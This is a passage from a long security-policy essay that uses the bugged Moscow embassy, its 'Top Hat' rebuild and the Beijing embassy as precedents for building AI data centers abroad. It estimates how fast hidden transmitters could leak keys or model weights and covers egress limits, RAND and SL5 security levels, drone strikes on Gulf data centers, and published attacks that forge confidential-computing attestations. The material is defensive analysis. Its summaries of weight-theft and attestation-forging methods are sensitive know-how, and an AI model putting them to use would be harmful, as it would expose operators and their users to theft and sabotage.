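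Even if Bakatin was honest, the plans he handed over may have been incomplete. He had run the KGB for only a few months, and his subordinates may not have told him everything. Arthur Hartman was the ambassador when construction stopped. In an interview published by ADST, which records diplomats' oral histories, he said he didn't know whether the plans were complete. In 1999, he also doubted that American intelligence knew exactly how the system was meant to work. Hartman had left Moscow years before the handover, so he may not have known what analysts learned from the plans, but nothing in his account suggests that the plans settled the matter.

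### Top Hat

Replacing part of a building avoids the need to find the bugs in the part removed. In March 1991 Ivan Selin, the State Department's under secretary for management, proposed a "top hat" for the Moscow chancery. Americans would remove the top floor and build three secure floors in its place, for up to $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Three New Stories for U.S. Embassy in Moscow Urged* (1991). This was cheaper than full demolition, which the administration still officially preferred. Secretary of State James Baker accepted the top hat only when it became clear that Congress would not pay for more.

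According to American Embassy Moscow, the State Department's brief history of the building, Russia agreed in June 1992 to let Americans build with American materials to a US-controlled design. Congress approved the project, by then called Secure Chancery Facilities, in October 1994, after appropriating $240 million for it. The architecture firm Hellmuth, Obata & Kassebaum (HOK), which had a Top Secret clearance, began the design in January 1995. A joint venture with the same clearance won the construction contract in May 1996.

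Accounts differ on how many floors the builders removed, partly because the plan kept changing. According to the State Department's history, they demolished the eight-story building "to the sixth floor slab" and then added four floors and a penthouse. The sixth-floor slab is the floor that people on the sixth story would stand on, so the sixth, seventh and eighth stories came off and five remained. Someone who took the slab for the sixth story's ceiling would count only two. But the department used the fifth floor as the transition to the controlled access area above, which makes sense only if the new construction began at the sixth. The finished building therefore has nine stories and a penthouse:

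8 original stories − 3 removed + 4 new = 9 stories

Demolition began in January 1997 and new construction in September. The contractor had no public telephone number and made its workers sign secrecy oaths. Armed American guards escorted materials, furniture and equipment into Russia from Finland. The builders also renovated the remaining floors, which the embassy planned to use for public functions and other low-security work. HOK's *United States Embassy Chancery and New Office Annex* describes the project as a vertical addition to a partly built base, designed to strict security criteria.

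The under secretary for management declared the building ready for occupation as of May 5, 2000, after officials certified that it complied with the law on construction security. According to the introduction to Hartman's interview, the building is only an extension of the current embassy and could never fully function as an embassy itself. This is hard to reconcile with the State Department's account, and the department is more likely to know how its own embassy works.

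Top Hat supports the persistence premise. The United States spent years studying the building and received the KGB's own plans, but still chose to replace the floors it would use for classified work. As far as the public record shows, it did not try to clean the five floors below well enough for such work.

It is less clear whether the project shows that building on a bugged base is safe. Officials rejected partial demolition in 1988 as less secure, then returned to it because of money. The certification shows that they later considered the risk acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell whether the upper floors have stayed free of bugs.

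### Taking over a data center shell

An American AI company could face a similar choice if it leased a data center from a developer in the host country. Suppose the developer has built a shell for the 100 MW example, with a frame, walls, a roof, cables in conduits under the floor, and a power and cooling plant. The American company plans to bring in its own 714 racks of servers, but it did not watch anyone build the rest.

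The company could fairly easily strip out the interior and replace the partitions, ceilings, cable trays, locks, cameras and the computers that control the building. If the shell has a steel frame and light wall panels, cleared workers could also take off the panels and inspect the bare steel, which would be much easier than checking Moscow's precast columns. A shell with load-bearing concrete walls would be closer to the Moscow case.

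The underground parts would be much harder to deal with. The company could dig trenches for new cables and abandon the old conduits, but it could not replace the foundations without knocking down the building. It could in principle replace the transformers, generators and chillers, but they are much of what it is paying the developer for, and replacing them as well as the halls would leave little advantage over building on an empty plot.

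Top Hat is an imperfect model for a data center. The lower floors of the chancery could stay bugged because the embassy could move its secret work upstairs. A secure data hall can't be separated from its base in the same way, because it needs 100 MW of electricity and a cooling system that can remove about as much heat. The embassy's upper floors need far less of both, so equipment installed by cleared workers can supply them more easily. Someone who had tampered with the data center's power or cooling equipment might not be able to copy model weights from there, but could perhaps shut down the cooling or track how much power the servers used.

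If the company built secure rooms inside the leased hall and left the developer's walls and roof around them, the result would be closer to the "safe rooms" that American officials rejected in 1988 than to Top Hat. A new hall beside the old one, sharing its power plant, would resemble the annex. To follow Top Hat more closely, the company would have to get the landlord's permission, clear the site down to the ground slab, and have trusted workers build a new hall on it.

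On the other hand, a bugged slab may do less harm in a data center than in an embassy. The KGB wanted to hear diplomats talk, but a microphone in the floor of a server hall would mostly pick up fan noise, and nobody can copy model weights from an overheard conversation. The company should probably worry more about the old data cables and control systems, which it can replace, than about the concrete.

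The developer might offer drawings of everything it had installed and a guarantee that it had hidden nothing. The company should treat these as Strauss treated Bakatin's plans. The drawings would help inspectors find what they showed, but they could be incomplete, because the developer might not know what a subcontractor had added or might be under orders from its government not to say. The guarantee would entitle the company to compensation only if someone found a hidden device.

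The company would also be under time pressure to accept the shell as it was. The United States opened its Moscow chancery almost 15 years after stopping work on it, and could wait that long because it had another embassy, though a bad one. A company with 51,000 accelerators on order might have nowhere else to put them. Even a quick rebuild could be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost $550 million, though their figure is for a site in the United States. If inspectors found something suspicious in the slab, executives would have a strong reason to let work continue and deal with the problem later, as American officials did in Moscow in 1982.

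## What a spy service would want from an AI data center

The KGB bugged the Moscow chancery to learn what American diplomats said and wrote, but a spy service that bugged an AI data center would usually want something else. This matters for the premise that data centers resemble embassies, because protection designed for an embassy may not suit a data center.

### Speech, keys and weights

Most of an embassy's secrets take up little data. A page of text is about 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and a compressed phone call takes roughly 10 kilobits per second. A hidden transmitter that sends only 10 kilobits per second, thousands of times slower than a good home internet connection, could therefore pass on a conversation as it happens. Diplomatic secrets, such as an informant's name or an ambassador's private opinion of a minister, may also stay useful for years.

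A data center holds a more varied set of targets:

- the model weights
- the encryption keys and passwords that protect them
- the questions and documents that users send to the model
- control of the machines, which would let someone run the model, alter it or shut it down

The user data most resembles an embassy's secrets. If a ministry or a defense company uses the model, its queries may be as revealing as diplomatic cables and take up just as little data. The model's weights are far larger, and they lose their value faster because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, AI systems need frequent updates to remain competitive.

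Microphones could still be useful to a spy service in some rooms. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, some of which an employee could give away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. But the researchers who know these things mostly work in offices, not in the server halls. An AI company's research office therefore resembles a chancery more than its data center does, and American companies have most of their research offices in the United States.

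### How long a hidden transmitter would need

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, and its owner stores each of them as 8 bits:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte

This is not an extreme size. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. Dividing the number of bits by the transmission rate gives the time that a hidden device would need:

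| Transmission rate | 256-bit encryption key | Page of text | All the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits a second | 0.03 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 25 years |
| 1 megabit a second | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.02 seconds | 93 days |
| 100 megabits a second | A few millionths of a second | Under a thousandth of a second | 22 hours |

A slow implant is therefore a greater threat to keys and passwords than to the weights. At 10 kilobits a second, the thief would not have all the weights until long after the model was out of date. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take three months, and the model might still be worth having. At 100 megabits a second, it would take less than a day, but a transmitter sending that much data would need more power and be easier to detect than one that is silent most of the time.

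Defenders can use the same reasoning to cap the amount of data that can leave a site, which is called egress limiting. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. For the model in the example, that would be 1 percent of the weights. Model weights are generally harder to compress than text, so an operator can compress the answers it sends to users and set a tighter cap. Anthropic already uses egress limiting, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

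*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable states, calls for hardware to enforce the cap so that it works even when nobody notices the theft. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and badly disrupt legitimate use.

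A cap on outgoing data covers only the connections that the operator knows about. An implant with its own transmitter would bypass the capped connection, so the operator would not count the data it sent. Construction security in a data center therefore has the specific job of preventing hidden connections. Thiergart and colleagues also specify radio shielding around the rooms that hold the weights. The shielding could block a transmitter that inspectors had missed.

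### What the table leaves out

Some of these times may be overestimates. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how a thief could compress the weights before sending them. If compression cut the file to a quarter of its size, the three times would fall to about six years, 23 days and under six hours. Using several transmitters or stealing a smaller model would also reduce the time.

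In another respect, the table makes theft look too easy, because it leaves out the difficulty of reading the weights. To read them, the device would need a connection to the computers or their cables, so tampered hardware threatens the weights more directly than tampered concrete does. Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted outside the processor that uses them, would further limit where a device could read them.

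The most important omission is that a thief does not have to send the weights through the implant. A stolen password might give access to the data center's own connections, which are much faster than any transmitter in the table. A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive. A stolen encryption key is useless without a copy of the encrypted weights or access to a system that accepts the key, but a spy service might get either one separately. The 25-year figure therefore covers only one slow way to steal the weights, so it is not an estimate of how long they are safe.

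### Altering or stopping the machines

Besides theft, which leaves the model working as before, Brookings lists covert access that lets an intruder manipulate AI systems. This has no close counterpart in the Moscow case, since a hidden microphone cannot alter the conversation it picks up. The transmission times do not protect against manipulation, because an intruder can introduce a change without sending a terabyte out.

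Alteration is easier to check for than copying in one respect, because an operator can compare a model with a trusted copy. RAND's 2024 recommendations include frequent comparisons of this kind for computer systems. Such a comparison can't detect theft, because stealing a copy leaves the original unchanged.

The check works best when a company trains a model in the United States and sends it abroad only to answer queries. If the company trains the model abroad, it may have no clean copy, because someone could have tampered with the model before it was finished. An attacker could also corrupt the training data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods for detecting corrupted data are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. A foreign training site may therefore need more protection against tampering than a site that only answers queries.

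The KGB had good reason to want a bugged embassy to run smoothly, since it could learn nothing from an empty one. A rival that wanted to hold back American AI might instead be content to sabotage a data center, and it could wait until a crisis to do so. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. At that rate, a week's outage would cost about $46 million in revenue.

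As Brookings notes, damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. This equipment holds no secrets, so a builder might leave it to ordinary contractors if theft were the only worry, but not if sabotage were a concern. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar distinction in their draft, which adopts the SCIF construction rules but applies more of them if the operator fears sabotage and the theft of research ideas as well as the theft of weights and keys.

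### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

An attacker can destroy a data center without having access to it. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AP noted that the usual guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop missiles.

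AWS divides each region into at least three zones so that its services can survive losing one. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, and several large banks reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there, and AWS declined to comment. If the claim is true, a company's choice of customers can affect whether its building becomes a target.

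A second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but an attacker's claim is weak evidence of what the missiles hit.

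*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that by September, AWS had concluded it could not restore data that customers kept only in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that Amazon had restored just five services at each of its damaged locations in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain. More than 130 were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

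An AI company could recover its weights after such an attack if it kept a copy elsewhere. Replacing the building and the chips would be much harder. The Journal's article put the cost of AI data centers at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the 100 MW example would cost at least $5 billion. Many ordinary insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

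The Journal reported that Emirati officials have discussed putting data centers underground and placing drone defenses near them. Brookings warns that such measures are costly and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. The UAE is also considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM.

Spreading a data center across several sites would make it harder to destroy with drones but also harder to guard from spies, because each additional site would need its own guards, watchers and controlled deliveries during construction. Thiergart and colleagues also want each group of machines that can read the weights to stay within one facility, and any large data transfer between facilities to be made on encrypted physical media. They admit that this may make training a model across several sites infeasible.

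So far, the attacks have slowed the Gulf's plans but not ended them. The Journal reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the campus. In late October, EnterpriseAM reported that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the region had generally continued, despite new Iranian threats against governments and firms that help American AI companies.

### Hostile, friendly and changeable hosts

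In Moscow, the government hosting the US embassy was also the adversary trying to spy on it. RAND's 2024 analysis mostly assumed that a foreign state would have to steal weights secretly from outside. It warned that weights would be significantly harder for companies to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. The Soviet Union fits that description, which suggests that the embassy method faced a harder opponent in Moscow than a data center would face in most friendly countries.

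In a friendly host country, the main danger may come from a third country's intelligence service. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe this risk in shared data centers, where several companies rent racks in the same building. They report that shared sites make up more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company might have a Chinese tenant one rack away, and local contractors regularly replace equipment. Shah and Feldman argue that tampering in person can take less effort than a complicated hack, especially overseas, where American oversight is weaker.

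Shah and Feldman do not give an example of a rival stealing weights this way. A company with a building to itself would not have neighbors, but it would still have contractors. The United States has also done little to manage the risk. According to Shah and Feldman, a 2024 proposal to make American cloud providers verify their customers is effectively dead, and so is a January 2025 rule on where and how companies could store model weights.

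A friendly host can help in ways the Soviet Union never would have. Its police can investigate a suspicious contractor, and its security service may want to catch the same foreign spies. But American investigators have less reach abroad, so the company would depend on the host's competence and goodwill. There are also secrets that friendly governments would like to learn. Brookings notes that even close allies have intelligence and legal systems whose powers to demand access may not suit the United States.

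The third possibility is that the host changes sides. Iran was an American partner until its revolution in 1979, and militants seized the US embassy in Tehran that November. Construction security helps little in such a case, because an adversary that can occupy the building does not need a hidden device. The change could also be more gradual. Transformer reported that G42, which leads the 5-gigawatt campus, promised to cut ties with its Chinese suppliers when it wanted American chips. The promise may well be sincere, but it shows that a partner's alignment can change with its interests.

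The militants in Tehran pieced shredded embassy documents back together, but a company that stored its weights encrypted could make them unreadable by erasing every copy of the key, which is far smaller than the weights. Staff would have to do this in time, and the host would still have the 51,000 accelerators.

Brookings also worries that a host could stay friendly but gain influence over American decisions because the data centers are so expensive to move. Its August 2026 paper argues that policymakers need to decide which AI systems and tasks can go to which countries, and under what conditions. The paper, the first in a planned series, does not yet offer a way to make that decision, but it describes the risks of building overseas as greatest at sites that develop frontier models, including sites that run models for research.

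### RAND's security levels and what followed

Much of the current discussion uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They then defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop |
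|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The Moscow bugging would belong at the top of this scale, since the KGB worked on it for years and used whole factories. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists mostly agreed about the lowest two levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

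Several groups have built on the scale since then. The nonprofit SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029 and published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. The draft describes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Besides the SCIF construction rules, it calls for a network with no outside connections, shielded racks and at least two authorized people present in secure areas.

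Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though the document does not say they endorse all of it. RAND's July 2026 work on algorithmic insights added a parallel set of five levels for research ideas.

The standard is still a plan. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and adds that securing the facilities and their hardware supply chains would probably take years.

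### Easier ways to steal the weights

A skeptic could reply that a sensible spy service would ignore the building, because an employee with the right access can copy a file and a hacker can work from another continent. Either would be quicker than bugging a column and waiting for the data center to open. RAND's specialists generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Their list of 38 attack methods includes eavesdropping, hidden portable devices and tampered equipment, but has no separate entry for bugging a building during construction.

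The public record does not show that anyone needs to go to such lengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by any route as of December 2025. Its example of a security breach at a leading AI company is an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. But the Moscow case showed that a successful bug can go undetected for years, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

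The skeptic is probably right about a company with ordinary security. If dozens of employees can download the weights, the company should fix that before it pays for security-cleared workers to pour its concrete. But RAND warned that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Once a company has disconnected its secure network, capped outgoing data and restricted access to a few people, a spy service would have much more reason to tamper with construction and build in a hidden way to get data out. Embassies reached this point decades ago, when guards, safes and codes made it hard to steal secrets more directly.

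The company also has to decide on construction first, because it can tighten network rules or remove an employee's access after the data center opens but cannot easily replace the foundations. Thiergart and colleagues count facility construction among the measures that organizations must plan years ahead. A company that expects to need SL5 in 2029 may therefore have to pay for secure construction now, while hackers can still get in through its network.

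Even a company that did all this might remain vulnerable to its own staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can ever be good enough against the most capable states. If such checks can't be, a spy service may still find it easier to recruit a technician than to hide a bug in a column.

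## The Beijing embassy and the size of the area to be secured

The premise that data centers resemble embassies also depends on how much of the building must be secured, because the embassy method uses cleared workers and guarded shipments, which are both scarce. The American embassy in Beijing is a good test because the United States built it from the ground up after the Moscow failure, in the capital of another rival with a capable spy service.

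### One American building among five

Michael Boorstein, who directed the State Department's Beijing office from 1999 to 2000, recalled in an oral history from ADST (2016) that the department organized the Beijing project like the rebuilding of the Moscow embassy because of the "very heavy focus on security".

Officials broke ground on February 10, 2004, and construction started that May, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *New Embassy Complex in Beijing Fact Sheet*. President George W. Bush dedicated the embassy on August 8, 2008, the day the Beijing Olympics opened. The compound covers 10 acres and has an eight-story chancery, a three-story office building, a consular building, quarters for the Marine guards, and a structure for parking and utilities. The embassy puts the total at 500,000 square feet, while the New York Sun's *New Embassy Is a Firm U.S. Flag in China* gave 600,000,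 possibly because the two counted different spaces.

Only the chancery got the full embassy method. According to The New York Sun, American craftsmen built it entirely with American supplies, while Chinese and American workers built the other four buildings with materials from various sources. John Holleran, a State Department architect, answered "Moscow" when the newspaper asked him to explain the difference.

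About 500 American workers were building the key portions of the embassy in 2006, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *US, China work on spy-proof embassies* (Agence France-Presse, in Dawn, 2006). According to the embassy's fact sheet, 10,000 local workers helped with the compound. That figure probably covers everyone who worked there over four years, so it can't be used with the first to calculate the ratio of Chinese to American workers on a given day.

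The chancery also had its own supply line. In October 2004 the diplomatic courier Stephen Moffit spent 19 days on a cargo ship from Los Angeles to guard a single container, according to the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's *Diplomatic Couriers Sail to China with New U.S. Embassy* (2004). He watched it in every port and twice climbed 40 feet below deck with a flashlight to inspect it. The bureau planned about one such voyage a month for three years to deliver 2,000 containers, or about 56 per voyage, for what it called a "completely classified building". The containers were to hold safes, furniture and computers as well as construction materials.

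### Where to draw the line

The principle behind the Beijing compound is to use the expensive method only where people will handle secrets and to build the rest more or less normally. Visa applicants walk through the consular building every day, so shipping its bricks under guard would add little security.

Access to the secured area also has to stay restricted after the building opens. When a Chinese reporter repeatedly asked why the press could not see the chancery, the project's director, William Prior, replied that there was no reason to bring over American workers and materials "if I'm just going to let anybody in the building".

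In Beijing, the secure area was a whole building, the chancery, which shares no columns or floor slabs with its neighbors. This separates it more completely than the secure floors in Moscow, which the builders of Top Hat had to connect to Soviet-built ones.

At Category I and II posts, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires specialists to start watching uncleared workers as soon as those workers begin on public or administrative areas beside a SCIF, even if work on the SCIF itself has not started. A builder who plans a small secure area therefore still has to pay for monitoring in the space around it.

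### China's precautions, and the problem of repairs

China was just as careful in Washington, where it built a 250,000-square-foot embassy at about the same time, from June 2005 to July 2008. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing plans its new Washington embassy colossus* reported that China planned to bring in several hundred of its own workers for most of the core construction, mainly to prevent bugging. Architizer, an architecture website, credits Chinese workers with the entire building. Agence France-Presse reported that China also imported materials and equipment for the key portions.

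The South China Morning Post linked this caution to unconfirmed reports that China had found bugs in a Boeing aircraft it had bought for its leaders. Whether or not those reports are true, China's own intelligence services know what they could do with access to a construction site. Its decision to pay for imported workers is therefore some evidence that the opening premise is right and that experts consider the embassy method worth the trouble, though it does not show that the method succeeds.

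A later dispute in Beijing shows that an embassy still needs secure supplies after it is built. The air conditioning and an elevator broke in a newer annex at the American embassy, and China demanded close inspections of the replacement parts, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Blocked Bid to Impose Reciprocal Curbs on Chinese Building* (2017). American security officials feared that the inspectors would plant devices in the parts. The repairs stalled, and staff worked in the heat.

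The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, relied mostly on unnamed officials and seems to have confused the annex with the 2008 chancery. The State Department declined to comment on the dispute and said only that the annex was open and working. But the problem is plausible, and it would be worse in a data center. If 5 percent of the 51,000 accelerators in the 100 MW example needed replacing each year, technicians would install about seven a day for as long as the site operated.

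### What silence about Beijing proves

There appears to be no public report of listening devices in the Beijing chancery. The summary of a public inspection report by the State Department's inspector general describes recommendations on matters such as consular work, contracting and earthquake surveys of staff housing, but none about listening devices. However, the government probably wouldn't disclose such a discovery in a public report.

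A rough calculation shows how little the silence is worth. Suppose someone thought in 2008 that there was a 30 percent chance that China had bugged the chancery, and a 10 percent chance that the public would have heard about any bugs by now. Out of 100 chanceries like this one, 70 would be clean and 30 bugged, and 3 of the bugged ones would have made the news. That leaves 97 that did not, of which 27 are bugged:

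27 ÷ 97 ≈ 28 percent

Years without a report would have lowered the estimate by only two percentage points. That result depends on the 10 percent figure, which is invented, but even at 50 percent the estimate would fall only to about 18 percent. The Moscow bugs became public partly because Congress had to decide whether to pay for a new building. If American inspectors found a few devices in Beijing and could deal with them quietly, Congress would have no such decision to debate.

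### How much of a data center holds secrets

Embassy staff can gather their secrets into one building because people and papers can move. Operators of a data center that serves an AI model have less choice about where to keep the weights, which have to be in the accelerators that answer the queries.

Return to the model with one trillion parameters, whose weights take up 1 terabyte. Assume that the operator spreads each copy over eight accelerators. A rack of 72 then holds nine copies, and if the whole site serves this model:

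9 copies per rack × 714 racks = 6,426 copies

A thief could get all of a model's weights from any one rack. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to scramble weights in accelerator memory, points out that common AI software keeps them there permanently, in large unbroken blocks, and reads them in a predictable order. The secure area therefore has to include nearly all of the computing floor, along with the storage and network equipment that handles the weights.

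This sounds enormous, but AI racks pack a great deal of computing into a small space. If each rack takes up 40 square feet, including its share of the aisles:

714 racks × 40 square feet = 28,560 square feet

Even if a real hall needed three times as much space, the total would be about 86,000 square feet, or a sixth of the Beijing compound. In the United States, Oak Ridge National Laboratory is planning a larger facility of about 329,000 square feet, with two data halls, that will follow the SCIF standards. Floor area alone is therefore a poor objection to using embassies as a precedent.

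Electricity and cooling are a harder problem. A 100 MW computing floor needs heavy cables and large pipes that must pass through the secure walls, and the equipment they connect to can take up far more room than the racks. In Beijing, mixed crews apparently built the parking and utility structure, since it was one of the four buildings outside the American-only rule. An embassy can tolerate some risk there because a power cut is mostly an inconvenience. If a data center's owner is worried about sabotage as well as theft, the transformers and chillers also belong inside the secure area, which then covers most of the site.

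The owner has three main ways to make the area smaller.

### Putting the best model in one hall

The company could confine its most valuable weights to a single hall and build only that hall by the embassy method. If it set aside 100 of the 714 racks, they would draw 14 MW and hold 7,200 accelerators and 900 copies of the weights. The other 614 racks would run older or smaller models in ordinary halls. This is the closest match to Beijing, with one carefully constructed building among several ordinary ones.

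This would make the company less flexible. Operators like to shift racks from one model to another as demand changes, but the best model could never run in the ordinary halls. If demand for it peaked at 200 racks' worth, half the customers would have to wait or accept a weaker model while accelerators next door sat idle.

The company would also have to guess in advance how large the secure hall should be, because under the embassy rule on maximum demolition it would have to shut down and gut a working hall to extend the secure one. It would be wiser to build the secure hall larger than necessary and fill the spare racks with less capable models. When a newer model replaces the best one, the company could move the old weights to the ordinary halls and free up secure racks without any construction.

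### Relying on confidential computing

Confidential computing could in principle shrink the secure area much further, to the inside of the chips. The processor sets up a protected environment that other software on the machine cannot read, and it encrypts data that leaves this environment. It can also produce an attestation, which is a signed report of the hardware and software that are running. A distant owner sends the key to the weights only after verifying this report. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance on its agenda and stresses that it has to protect the whole process, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer.

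NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers the technology to developers of the most advanced models for use around the world. Its Vera Rubin system treats a rack of 72 graphics chips and 36 central processors as one protected unit. The company claims up to 98 percent of normal performance. In the 100 MW example, a 2 percent loss would be equivalent to losing about 1,000 accelerators, which would probably cost less than many construction measures.

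Research from 2025 and 2026 gives several reasons not to rely on it alone. One is that code and data, including the model's weights, must be unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory while it works, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the system on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The design is not meant to stop an attacker who opens the chip package and probes that memory. Gu and colleagues consider this attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip, while *CloakLM* treats it as a real way to recover weights. A spy service with several years and spare chips might be willing to destroy a few.

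A much cheaper attack targets the central processor, on which NVIDIA's system depends. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. They made it for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

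The device picks up only encrypted data, but Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can recognize a repeated value. Chuang and colleagues recorded the processor as it prepared a small table of values for signing a message, then watched which entries it looked up. Each lookup revealed part of a secret number. With a table of 16 entries, for example, one lookup reveals 4 bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. They worked out an Intel key used to vouch for the machine from a single signature.

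With that key, they could forge attestations. They passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer while their own computer ran the work unprotected. An AI company that trusted a forged report could send a thief the key to its weights. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

The attack requires someone to open the server and attach the interposer, and the researchers also changed the operating system. A bribed technician or a site operator under orders from its government might be able to do both, but a listening device hidden in a concrete column could not.

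Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to stop attacks requiring physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that machines in closely guarded data centers are better protected from such attacks. Relying on the building's security is reasonable for a cloud customer in Virginia, but circular for a company that wants confidential computing because it does not trust the building.

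Some proposed fixes are circular in the same way. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes systems that tie a machine's attestation to evidence that it is a registered computer in a secured data center. These systems could stop a thief from using a computer elsewhere to impersonate a machine at the site, but they still depend on someone securing the site.

Some weaknesses can be exploited through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on one generation of AMD server processors that extracted a root secret, which a chip uses to derive its attestation keys. Walls and builders with security clearances would not help against this attack.

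Confidential computing is still worth having. It makes a tap on the connection between processor and accelerator far less useful, and it prevents many administrators from accessing the model weights. A company that uses it can shift some of its attention from bugs in the building's columns to who opens the servers. However, anyone who controls the host computer can still shut it down.

### Keeping the best model at home

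The company could also keep its most valuable weights in the United States and run only lesser models abroad. This is the only one of the three options that protects the best model even if the builders, the guards and the chips all fail, because its weights are never in the building. Governments already do this to some extent with embassies, which receive only the secrets they need.

Customers near the overseas site could still use the best model over the internet. Abu Dhabi is roughly 11,000 kilometers from Virginia, and light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second:

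22,000 km there and back ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.11 seconds

Real cable routes are longer, but most people waiting for a written answer would hardly notice the delay. So distance is a weak reason to send the weights abroad.

The shortage of electricity in the United States is a better objection, because every query sent back there uses American power. A host government that has supplied land and electricity for an advanced data center may also object to one that runs last year's models, and it may require some customers' data to stay in the country.

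The lesser models and the questions that users send them would also need some protection, but the loss would be smaller and would shrink as the models aged. A company unsure about its overseas site would probably do best to start with older models and add a secure hall for the newest ones only if customers there need them. It would have to reserve the space and design the hall at the start, because one of the embassy rules is very hard to satisfy later.

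### Shielding has to come first

Machines give off stray signals, called emanations. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires builders of embassy SCIFs to design countermeasures against them, known as TEMPEST, into the building in advance. A certified specialist reviews the construction plans and recommends any countermeasures the room needs. If the electronics need radio shielding, the builder puts it in the walls.

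The reason for doing this early is that radio shielding works only if it is continuous, and a working hall is full of openings. An opening lets through signals whose waves are short enough to fit. For a round metal duct with air in it, the lowest frequency that passes freely is approximately:

frequency in gigahertz ≈ 17.6 ÷ diameter in centimeters

A duct 100 centimeters wide passes signals above about 0.18 gigahertz, which includes the 1 to 2 gigahertz at which accelerators typically run. The usual remedy is to fill the opening with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. Tubes 1 centimeter wide greatly weaken signals below 17.6 gigahertz, provided they are several times longer than they are wide. But they also obstruct the air, so the cooling system needs larger openings or stronger fans, which are easy to include in the design but expensive to add once the hall is built.

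The newest AI halls should be easier to shield than older, air-cooled ones, because racks that draw 140 kW rely mainly on liquid cooling, and water pipes can be far smaller than air ducts. Removing 100 MW of heat takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. Air that warmed by the same amount would have to flow at about 8,300 cubic meters a second. The power cables need filters to stop signals from escaping along them. Optical fibers are less of a problem because they carry light instead of electricity.

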